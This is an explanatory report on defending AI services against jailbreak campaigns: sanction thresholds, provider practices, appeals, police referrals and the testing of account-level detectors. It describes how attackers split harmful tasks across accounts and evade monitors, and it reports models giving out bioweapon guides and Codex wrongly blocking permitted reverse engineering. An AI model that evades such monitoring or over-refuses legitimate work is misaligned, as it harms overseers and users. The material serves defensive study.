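OpenAI rates a jailbreak by checking first how much forbidden help it unlocks, then how much worse the model performs while jailbroken. For cybersecurity, it uses ExploitBench, a benchmark of exploit writing. The second check matters because jailbreaks often make the model's answers worse. In Anthropic's challenge, successful jailbreaks scored lower on average than a model without safeguards on seven of the eight questions, including one where they earned 6.0 points compared with 9.6. Part of the gap is probably because participants moved on as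 soon as an answer passed.

Anthropic's scale covers only cybersecurity. An operator could apply the same axes to chemistry or biology, but would need its own rubric. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it is working with industry partners on a common rating system for jailbreaks, which would let companies compare their findings.

### How much evidence each response needs

A response is worthwhile if the harm it is expected to prevent exceeds the harm it is expected to do to innocent people. Let $p$ be the probability that the account really is attacking, $H$ the harm that the response would prevent in that case, and $L$ the loss to the user if they are innocent. The operator should act when $pH > (1-p)L$, or

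$$p > \frac{L}{L+H}.$$

Suppose that banning an innocent user does 100 units of harm. If banning an attacker would prevent 25 units, the operator should be more than 80% sure that the user is an attacker before imposing a ban. If the subject is nerve agents and the ban would prevent 900 units, the operator needs to be more than 10% sure.

With that second figure, up to nine in ten of the banned users could be innocent, but the calculation compares a ban only with doing nothing. Suppose that an extra check on every answer would do one unit of harm to an innocent user and prevent 800 of the 900 units of harm. A ban would then prevent only 100 more units than the check and do 99 more to an innocent user, so the operator would need to be about 50% sure before banning. Mild measures make harsh ones harder to justify, which is the main argument for a graded system. The operator still has to measure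 how often its alarms are right to estimate $p$.

| Response, from mildest to most severe | Cost to an innocent user |
|---|---|
| Extra check before output appears | A pause, or one lost answer if the check is wrong |
| Stricter refusal boundary | No help with much legitimate security or laboratory work |
| Weaker model, or loss of one advanced ability | Worse results, possibly on every subject |
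| Block on one end user | Loss of the AI features in one customer's application |
| Suspension or ban | Loss of the account, its history and perhaps prepaid credit |
| Loss of access for an organisation | An outage for everyone who uses the customer's product |

### What OpenAI and Anthropic do

OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for developers, describes delayed streaming as an initial response to a user who may be breaking the rules. OpenAI holds back the whole answer while it runs more checks, and shows it to the user only if it passes. For higher-risk uses of GPT-6 Astra, a classifier that reads the model's internal activity can also pause an answer partway through, and a separate check then determines whether the answer continues.

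OpenAI also trained Astra with a stricter refusal boundary that it can switch on for accounts it considers higher risk. Under this setting, the model refuses most of the dual-use cybersecurity requests that it would normally allow. OpenAI's monitors also examine more context for these users. This directs the most resource-intensive monitoring at a small number of accounts, and the extra context may give reviewers the evidence they need to clear someone. An innocent user placed under this setting can still use the model for letters or ordinary code, but a security engineer may be unable to do their job.

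Removing a single ability falls between a stricter boundary and a ban. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) lists restricting access to the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities among the company's possible responses. Anthropic gave itself the option of disabling Claude's computer-use tool for accounts that showed signs of misuse. Moving the whole account to a weaker model would be simpler but would also make the user's unrelated work worse.

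OpenAI reviews and acts on whole accounts through a process it calls actor-level enforcement. When an account reaches a risk threshold, which varies between products, it may go through a deeper automated review and sometimes a manual one. OpenAI may then add monitoring, tighten the account's filters, invite the user to apply for a trusted-access programme, or suspend or ban the account. If the user shows malicious intent or a pattern of escalation, OpenAI may also act against dual-use work that it would otherwise accept. For Astra, it gives the example of repeated attempts to chain exploits together.

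For API customers, OpenAI can block one end user through the safety identifier described earlier. It does this when it is highly confident of a violation, and currently applies these blocks to suspicious activity in biology and chemistry. OpenAI cannot currently unblock an identifier, so if the block is a mistake, the developer's only practical remedy may be to give the person a new one. Blocked users could also get a new identifier by opening a new account, which OpenAI asks developers to prevent.

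An organisation gets more warning. If its traffic repeatedly reaches high risk thresholds, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue beyond a stated period, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to GPT-5. A developer that keeps records for each user can use that time to find and remove the person responsible.

Anthropic can add instructions to Claude's system prompt, the text that sets how the model should behave, during a conversation, for example when a classifier detects a possible attempt to write spam or malware. It also investigates patterns of violations and may warn the account holder or, in severe cases, close the account.

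Anthropic runs more powerful classifiers offline to find jailbreaks and failed attempts after they happen. These classifiers don't have to keep up with a live conversation, so they can use more computation than the filters that block answers. They can also help measure how often people discover new jailbreaks.

### Mistakes, silence and appeals

In October 2026, OpenAI closed the account of a security researcher who had been examining the software on his own Samsung television, citing "cyber abuse". He lost access to about $500 in credit, according to *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). Eleven days later, OpenAI restored the account and apologised, saying it had been "incorrectly deactivated".

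VPNLab.io's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026) reports that other users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also received warnings and bans. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code said it refused to decompile programs, but they reported no bans. An OpenAI engineer called the Codex blocks "mostly accidental" and said the company allowed reverse engineering and was working on a fix.

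Critics argue that such mistakes harm security as well as the people concerned. Researchers who check what data household devices send to their manufacturers are moving to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. Koebler (2026), in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*, sees these models as the future of this work. Providers can't monitor a model running on someone else's machine, so overenforcement that pushes users to open-weight models also reduces what defenders can see.

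Before Astra's release, OpenAI warned in *Path to Astra* that extra checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work that didn't appear directly related to cybersecurity. Both of its system cards call account-level enforcement "a coarse tool". OpenAI's response is to keep adjusting its safeguards and to expand trusted access for defenders. That is a reasonable plan for professionals who can prove who they are, but it helps hobbyists less.

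A second complaint is about sanctions without notice. VPNLab.io's *ChatGPT deactivates accounts without warning, even Pro* (2026) collects reports from users who said they lost their accounts from November 7 onward without an email or explanation. Several said OpenAI rejected their appeals within minutes. One reported being enrolled in an OpenAI access programme for cybersecurity specialists. These reports are unverified, and OpenAI had not explained the closures when the article appeared.

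Companies have a reason to say little, because a detailed explanation can show an attacker which attempt the detector caught. Privacy can also limit what they explain. Astra has a separate monitor that can pause a conversation when the model itself appears to be misbehaving, and OpenAI says its privacy commitments, including zero retention, mean it cannot always give a detailed explanation.

Hiding a lasting restriction from the user is hard to justify. A notice can name the general subject, the restriction and the way to appeal without revealing how the detector works. An attacker learns little from this, since they can already see the refusals. An innocent user learns that their account's status is causing the refusals, so they don't waste days rewording requests and drawing more flags. Silently changing the model's answers is especially risky, because someone may rely on a poor answer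 without knowing that the provider has limited the model's help. Silence is easier to defend during a pause of a few seconds or a short investigation into a serious attack.

Automating a measure is also easier to defend when the measure soon ends on its own. A system can delay an answer automatically, but a person should read the evidence before the operator bans an account. OpenAI says users can appeal and that it reviews the appeals. To be useful, an appeal should go to a reviewer who did not make the original decision, and the operator should keep the account's data until the appeal ends.

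When an appeal succeeds, the operator should restore the account, remove the mistaken flags from the user's history, undo any links that led it to sanction other accounts, and correct anything it told other companies. Otherwise the same evidence may lead to another ban.

### Making room for good-faith researchers

A researcher who jailbreaks a model to expose its weaknesses sends much the same messages as an attacker. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, people who circumvent the company's safeguards may lose access. Formal programmes let researchers test models this way with permission.

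Anthropic's 2025 bounty programme paid $1,500 to $26,000 for universal jailbreaks concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with larger rewards for better ones. The company calculated that a skilled tester who needed 50 hours to earn a top reward would make $520 an hour. It later used HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, to open a programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. OpenAI gave testers at four private firms special access to Astra, including feedback on which safeguard had blocked an attempt.

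Professionals who need dangerous-looking help for legitimate work can apply for trusted access. In a test of writing proof-of-concept exploits, which show that a flaw is real, Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks under ordinary settings and 92% under OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme for defenders. Under the programme, it fully completed only 3.5% of a broader set of cybersecurity requests, so approval does not remove every restriction. Anthropic manually reviews the legitimacy and information security of users' organisations before exempting those users from its real-time filters.

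Independent researchers often belong to no programme. An operator can protect them with a safe harbour, a published promise not to punish research that meets certain conditions. The conditions might require researchers to use their own accounts, avoid real victims, stop once they have shown that a jailbreak works, and report it privately within a few days. Reviewers could check most of these conditions from the logs. Asking researchers to register their accounts beforehand would make the checks faster and give the operator known attacks for testing its detectors.

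### Using one campaign to stop the next

A confirmed jailbreak should lead to several fixes, because the quickest one, adding the template's fingerprint to a blocklist, stops only close copies. The operator can do this within hours, then search its stored records for earlier uses.

Adjusting the classifier takes longer and covers more variations. Anthropic says it can often do this within one to ten days, but an attack that exposes a fundamental weakness may require weeks or months of work on a new defence. Anthropic's choice of response depends on whether the jailbreak is public, how good and how broad it is, and what the fix would cost and how it would affect legitimate users. The effect on legitimate users is easy to neglect in an emergency. For example, a hurried rule against role-play templates could block novelists for weeks.

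Old jailbreaks should also stay in a test set, so that a later update doesn't let them work again. OpenAI runs these tests and tries systematic variations of known attacks. On a set of high-risk biology jailbreaks, Astra refused 97.3%, compared with 5.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is unfair to the older model because OpenAI's attacker models had designed the prompts to beat earlier systems. But half the prompts came from an attacker whose output OpenAI had kept out of training, so Astra had learned more than a list of known examples.

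A fix needs to be attacked again before it can be considered complete. During tests of GPT-5.5, the UK AI Security Institute took six hours of expert effort to find a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then made several changes, but the institute could not check whether the final set-up worked because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem.

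The operator should finish triage before using a campaign as training data. Prompts from a company testing its own product are still real jailbreaks and useful examples. But if the sender was a nurse rewording a question the filter had wrongly refused, labelling the prompts as attacks would train the filter to keep refusing such questions.

Sharing a discovery can protect other companies' users, particularly when the same jailbreak template works on several models. OpenAI shares threat intelligence with some API customers whose products handle a lot of cybersecurity work, while others keep seriously suspicious content for OpenAI to investigate. Anthropic publishes some of its findings in threat reports. A common severity scale would help companies that receive many warnings decide which to read first.

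Publishing a working jailbreak makes it easier to find, which raises its score on Anthropic's discoverability axis. Companies can avoid this by privately exchanging template fingerprints, severity levels and fixes. They should be much more careful about sharing the names of suspected users. If one company mistakes a researcher for an attacker and the others act on its report, the researcher may lose access to every major model at once, with no single place to appeal. Each company should treat a shared name as a reason to look at its own evidence.

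### When to tell the authorities

Most jailbreak attempts give no reason to call the police. OpenAI notifies them when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, which can be difficult to judge. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) describes one such case. In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged an account for violent content. After human review, OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. In February 2026, the account holder allegedly killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

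*Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson, a law firm critical of OpenAI, says that about a dozen of the company's employees had reviewed the activity and that some wanted to contact the police. It also gives OpenAI's argument for restraint, that referring people to the police too often could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced.

O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, told the Canadian government in a letter that reviewers had not identified credible and imminent planning at the time. OpenAI had since relaxed its criteria, so a user no longer had to mention a target, a method and a time before the company could refer the case. It would have referred the account under the new criteria. O'Leary also disclosed that the suspect had a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI's system for catching repeat offenders had missed. OpenAI found that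 account only after the suspect's name became public.

A ban protects the company's service but may not protect anyone else, because the banned person can open another account or use another model. It also leaves the company with less information about what that person does next. The case above was not a jailbreak campaign, but the same problems arise when a company bans someone for jailbreaking.

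The same problem arose in July 2026, when The Wall Street Journal reported that, since the previous summer, hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons and poisons. According to The Decoder's summary, *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, some received step-by-step guides that employees thought high school biology students could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts but reported none to the authorities, and no law required it to. Executives had reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers.

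Reporting all of these people would probably have sent police after many who were curious, writing fiction or testing the model. A police visit is also harder to undo than a ban. But suspending an account doesn't take back instructions its owner has already read, so the case for a referral is much stronger once a dangerous request has succeeded. The best additional evidence is that the person has taken a step outside the conversation, such as buying materials, finding a place to work or choosing a victim. Persistent follow-up questions about practical problems are also evidence, but many failed jailbreaks alone show little about danger to others.

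OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the company gave no breakdown, so the figure doesn't show how many referrals concerned weapons or how many were justified. More detail may come in 2027, when OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report, according to Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026).

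By contrast, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material in the first half of the year. US law requires providers to report such apparent material, but mostly leaves referrals about violence or weapons to their judgement.

An operator should therefore decide in advance what its criteria are, who makes the decision and whom they contact. After Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI promised to set up direct points of contact with Canadian police. The operator should also preserve the relevant records before it closes an account, because a routine 30-day deletion could destroy the evidence while staff are still deciding what to do.

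## Testing whether the detection works

Before deciding how to respond to alarms, an operator needs to know how often they are right. Accuracy per message, the share of messages a detector labels correctly, is the wrong measure. If 1,000 of a day's ten million messages belong to campaigns, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99.99% accurate, even though it misses all 1,000.

Counting only the attack messages is better but can still hide failures. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) tested a filter for Reflection AI's model Beam by replaying attacks that had already got past Beam's safeguards. With the filter, the share of all attempts that succeeded without a flag fell 93%, from 8.27% to 0.56%. But a persistent attacker needs only one unflagged success, and at least one still occurred for 16 of the 88 prohibited aims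 tested, down from 77 without the filter.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Share of campaigns caught | Campaigns with a correct alarm, divided by all campaigns in the test |
| Attempts before the alarm | Jailbreak attempts the attacker makes before the first correct alarm |
| Alarms in time | Share of campaigns in which the alarm comes before the first prohibited answer |
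| False alarms per account-week | Innocent accounts marked in a week, divided by all innocent accounts |
| Analyst hours per true case | All review time, including time spent on false alarms, divided by confirmed cases |

Brown and colleagues used versions of the first two measures to test their monitor for attacks split across accounts. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any harmful request, and they averaged the number of attacker turns before that refusal. For missed campaigns, they included the full length in the average. This can make a detector look better than it is, because a missed campaign of eight turns adds less to the average than one caught on turn 20. The average is useful only alongside the share of campaigns caught.

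A monitor can also detect a campaign but miss most of its accounts. In Khilar's early tests on chat logs, when one version of the monitor raised an alarm, 94% to 100% of the accounts it named were colluders. But it named only 12% to 31% of the colluders, so an operator that closed those accounts would have left most of the colluders active.

The result can depend just as much on when a flag must come to count. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested monitors on transcripts of AI agents. A monitor got credit only if its first flag came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the step that achieved the attacker's goal. When attackers split a harmful task into innocent-looking requests, most monitors flagged 78% to 96% of the transcripts, at a false-alarm rate of up to 10%, but only 14% to 50% of first flags came within that window.

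Nearly all the other alarms came too early. An early alarm is a problem if it stops an agent during harmless work, but it is usually welcome in a jailbreak campaign because failed attempts are also evidence. A test of campaign detection therefore needs a deadline, set at the moment the attacker first gets a useful prohibited answer, more than it needs an earliest permitted time for an alarm.

A campaign test also needs to treat refusals differently. Most of the monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested flagged 28% to 48% of conversations in which the agent refused at the point where the harm would have begun. The researchers counted these flags as false alarms because no harm followed, but in a campaign test, flagging a refused attempt is correct if the sender was attacking.

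False alarms look rarer when counted per message than per user. A detector that wrongly marks one message in 100,000 has about a 0.2% chance of marking a user who sends 200 messages in a week. With a million such users, it would mark about 2,000 innocent people a week. Alfano and colleagues set their thresholds by whole sessions because a single false flag can interrupt an otherwise harmless session.

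### Two hundred attackers among a million accounts

Suppose that 200 of a service's million accounts are attacking in a given week. A detector catches 90% of them and wrongly marks 0.1% of the innocent accounts. It therefore raises 180 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is

$$\frac{180}{180 + 1{,}000} \approx 15\%.$$

To reach 90% precision with the same 180 correct alarms, the detector could raise only 20 false ones. Its false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.002%, or one innocent account in 50,000 each week.

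Neglecting how rare attackers are is called the base-rate fallacy. In 2000, the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson applied the idea to detecting computer intrusions. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that security researchers still lack a clear idea of what a low false-alarm rate is. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) gives the practical example of a detector for malicious computer commands that produced far more false alarms than the researchers had expected, which they later traced to the base rate.

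Precision also depends on the number of attackers. With 20 attackers instead of 200, the same detector would have a precision of under 2%. The F1 score, a commonly used average of precision and the share of attacks caught, varies in the same way. This detector would score 0.95 on a test with equal numbers of attackers and innocent users, but 0.26 on the service. Pramod and colleagues reject F1 for this reason and report the share of attacks caught at a fixed false-alarm rate.

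A second test can remove many of the false alarms. Suppose that, among the accounts the first detector marked, it confirms 90% of the attackers and only 5% of the innocent users. Suppose also that human reviewers spend 20 minutes on each case and confirm 95% of the attackers and 2% of the innocent users they see.

| Process | Attackers found | Innocent accounts marked | Precision | Review hours a week |
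|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 180 | 1,000 | 15% | 0 |
| Detector and human review | 171 | 20 | 90% | 393 |
| Detector and second test | 162 | 50 | 76% | 0 |
| Detector, second test and human review | 154 | 1 | 99% | 71 |

Human review alone would occupy about ten full-time staff and take 2.3 hours per true case. Running the second test before human review cuts the time per true case to 28 minutes, but the full process misses 46 of the 200 attackers instead of 29.

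The improvement depends on the two tests making different mistakes. If the first counts flags and the second runs another classifier on the same messages, the nurse and the crime novelist will probably fail both. If the second test wrongly confirmed half of the innocent accounts instead of 5%, precision would reach only 24%. Payment links, or a check on whether the attempts concentrate on one dangerous subject, would give more independent evidence.

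The malicious-commands study favours giving analysts extra false alarms to check over missing real attacks. This is reasonable when the alarms concern commands on a company's own computers. On a chat service, each false alarm may mean that a stranger reads an innocent person's conversations. If 0.1% of innocent accounts triggered a false alarm each week, and the errors were independent, about 5% would trigger at least one in a year.

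### Replaying traffic and adding known campaigns

A test can start by replaying stored traffic in its original order. At each point, the detector should use only the baselines and account links that it would have had at the time. If a payment record that arrived in June helps it link accounts in April, the test will overstate how well the detector works.

Replay measures false alarms and workload well, but it can't show how attackers would react. Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks from an automated attacker that had never received feedback from the new filter. An attacker who faced the filter directly might have changed methods after each block.

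The operator also knows the full extent of only a few campaigns in old traffic, and reviewing random accounts won't find many more. In the example above, the detector misses 20 attackers among almost a million accounts that raised no alarm, so a reviewer who read 1,000 of those accounts at random would find 0.02 attackers on average. A more practical option is for an authorised red team (a group that attacks a system to test it) to create campaigns that the operator can add to the traffic.

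These campaigns should vary in how densely the attempts come and how many accounts send them, and the test should include innocent groups that resemble them:

| What to add | What it tests |
|---|---|
| 60 attempts from one account in an evening | Running totals over a short period |
| One attempt in every 25 messages for three months | Long windows and baselines that adapt |
| 300 accounts with two attempts each | Text matching and account linking |
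| 30 accounts that start one at a time over eight weeks | Whether slow growth hides a campaign |
| 200 pupils with the same assignment | False alarms on coordinated innocent users |
| A company checking its own product with known jailbreaks | False alarms, and how well triage corrects them |

Tests often leave out how many accounts an attacker uses. The user-level tests in *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) assume that the provider can connect an attacker's sessions through a stable identifier, so they don't measure what happens when the attacker changes accounts.

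The amount of innocent traffic also affects test results. Brown and colleagues mixed their attacks with 10 or 100 times as many innocent conversations, for example 272 harmful ones among 27,200. Their monitor caught attacks up to 31% sooner than a standard one, but this advantage shrank as the proportion of innocent conversations grew. Even in the larger mixture, about 1% of conversations were harmful, whereas only 0.02% of the accounts in the base-rate example belong to attackers. An operator should test at the scale of its own service.

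Khilar scored each week of the final test with and without the added campaign, and counted a detection only if the alarm appeared with the campaign but not without it. Otherwise, a monitor that raised alarms constantly would seem to catch every campaign.

An operator can also have a red team run authorised jailbreak campaigns on the live service without telling its reviewers. This tests the whole process, including whether a tired reviewer dismisses a correct alarm. The red team's accounts shouldn't all connect from the operator's office network, or linking them will be unrealistically easy. Afterwards, the operator should remove the red team's messages from its baselines and its record of real attacks.

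### Keeping the final weeks untouched

The operator should design the detector on earlier weeks, freeze every setting, and run it once on later weeks that were not used for any design choice, as Khilar did. Choosing even one threshold on the test data can inflate the result. When Pramod and colleagues fixed the threshold on separate data, the share of split-up attacks flagged inside the window fell by about 12 percentage points on average for one of their main models.

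Related messages also have to stay on the same side of the split between training and test data. Alfano and colleagues did this with conversations that were grouped in the source data. If an operator puts half the variations of one jailbreak template on each side, the test will mostly measure whether the detector can recognise a template it was trained on.

Khilar wrote down predictions before each experiment and published all 184, including the 74 that failed. This makes it harder to present a lucky result as an expected one. Before the final test, an operator can likewise record what result would justify using the detector.

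Counting the wrong units can make a small test look large. Khilar's monitor raised no false alarms in 960 samples of accounts, but the samples came from only 24 weeks and users in the same week follow the same trends. If the true chance of a false alarm in a week were 12%, a run of 24 clean weeks would still happen about 5% of the time:

$$0.88^{24} \approx 5\%.$$

The upper limit on the rate is therefore about 12%. Treating the samples as independent would have given 0.3%. To show that a service-wide monitor raises false alarms in fewer than 1% of weeks, an operator would need about 300 weeks without a false alarm, or nearly six years. Most operators will have to accept a much less certain estimate.

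The same applies to added campaigns. If a detector catches 18 of 20, or 90%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%. The interval doesn't shrink if each campaign contains 100 messages instead of ten.

A detector that raises no false alarms in a test may still raise many in use. One of the classifiers that Alfano and colleagues compared raised none on 3,217 harmless coding sessions, but that result is still consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 0.12%. If each of a million accounts had one such session a week, that could mean up to 1,200 false alarms a week, more than in the base-rate example. Supporting a claim that the rate is no higher than 0.002% would take about 150,000 independent account-weeks without a false alarm.

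An operator should repeat the test after every change to the model or filter, running the old and new versions on the same traffic and campaigns. Some campaigns should be new each time, since designers learn to catch the old ones. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes that red teams keep working after a model's release and track new methods from social media and black markets.

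### Signs of a bad test

Some tests estimate the false-alarm rate by shuffling messages or accounts between weeks instead of resampling whole weeks. This breaks up innocent groups such as school classes, so the threshold looks safer than it is.

Another warning sign is that the detector's designers wrote the attacks, since they tend to write what they know how to catch. Corll's test of a scoring formula, described earlier, had this problem. Brown and colleagues did better by giving a red team full knowledge of the monitor for two months. The benchmark by Pramod and colleagues falls between the two. It takes its attacks from earlier research, but a single model wrote all the agent's replies, so a monitor might learn patterns specific to that model.

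A detector looks better than it is when the innocent traffic used to test it contains no difficult cases. At the same setting, Alfano and colleagues' filter flagged 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions but 5.73% of harmless cybersecurity questions. An operator that tested only on the coding sessions would badly underestimate how often security staff trigger alarms. The innocent traffic should also include Khilar's example of a customer running a maths test from several accounts.

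The scoring can also fail. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports that testers attacking Anthropic's first classifiers tended to target the weakest part of the system, which appeared to be the evaluation protocol rather than the safeguards. Operators should therefore have people read a sample of the supposed successes before counting them.

### What outsiders can check

Developers and outside testers have so far published much more about how models handle individual prompts than about how well developers detect campaigns.

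| Source | Prompts and conversations | Accounts and campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on GPT-5.5 | The model followed the rules in 92.8% of a set of challenging cybersecurity cases from real traffic | A description of account reviews, without rates |
| OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra | The model refused 91.5% of a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks | A description of account reviews, without rates |
| Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks* | Experts needed ten minutes to break one model and over seven hours to break another | None |

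OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes repeated attempts and users who combine permitted steps across sessions and accounts. The system card reports Astra's success against attackers who get several attempts, which is closer to a campaign than a single-prompt test would be. But these results measure how well the model resists attackers without the production safeguards, not whether OpenAI detects them.

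One result in the card does involve several conversations. When OpenAI tested Astra with a safeguard that combines safety signals from a user's conversations, the model improved on all the self-harm and violence tests. Those tests measure whether the model responds safely to a person at risk, so they provide little evidence of whether the safeguard would catch someone who keeps trying jailbreaks.

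Some traffic may be difficult to link. OpenAI's monitor for Astra's own misbehaviour cannot link certain API requests into one history because they carry no lasting conversation identifier. A campaign detector that relied on the same identifiers could not link those requests either.

Davies, who works on jailbreaks at the UK AI Security Institute, calls the time needed to break a model a "pretty rough metric". It is still useful here because it includes the failed attempts. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart, though the institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. At the average pace of Anthropic's testers, seven hours would allow about 800 attempts. That should give a campaign detector plenty of evidence, but the time alone doesn't show when the detector would have raised an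 alarm.

Red teams often have accounts that the developer won't ban, as in the UK institute's automated search, which took hundreds of thousands of queries. Clymer and colleagues explain that this can be sensible because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks and get more erratic results. In the evaluation they propose, the system tells testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A separate red team measures how long it takes to bypass the identity checks and open a new account.

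Suppose a tester finds a jailbreak after 30 hours and would have lost 40 accounts on the way. If each account takes two hours to replace, a real attacker would need another 80 hours, or 110 in total. Publishing only the 30 hours would leave out most of the protection. The 80-hour adjustment could be too large if attackers can buy accounts in bulk, or too small if the operator links each new account to the old ones.

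No developer appears to have published a measured detection rate or false-alarm rate for a deployed system that looks for jailbreak campaigns. The figures from Khilar and from Brown and colleagues come from research monitors, and companies' reports on the networks they have closed leave out the ones they missed. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether account-level monitoring at any major provider catches most campaigns or only a few.

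An independent tester could partly measure how well the detection works without reading customers' messages. With the developer's permission, the tester would run jailbreak campaigns from ordinary accounts that the developer could ban. The tester would keep the dates and accounts secret until the end, then compare them with the developer's alarms to find the share of campaigns caught and the number of attempts before each alarm. False alarms are harder to check from outside, but the number of successful appeals would give a minimum count.
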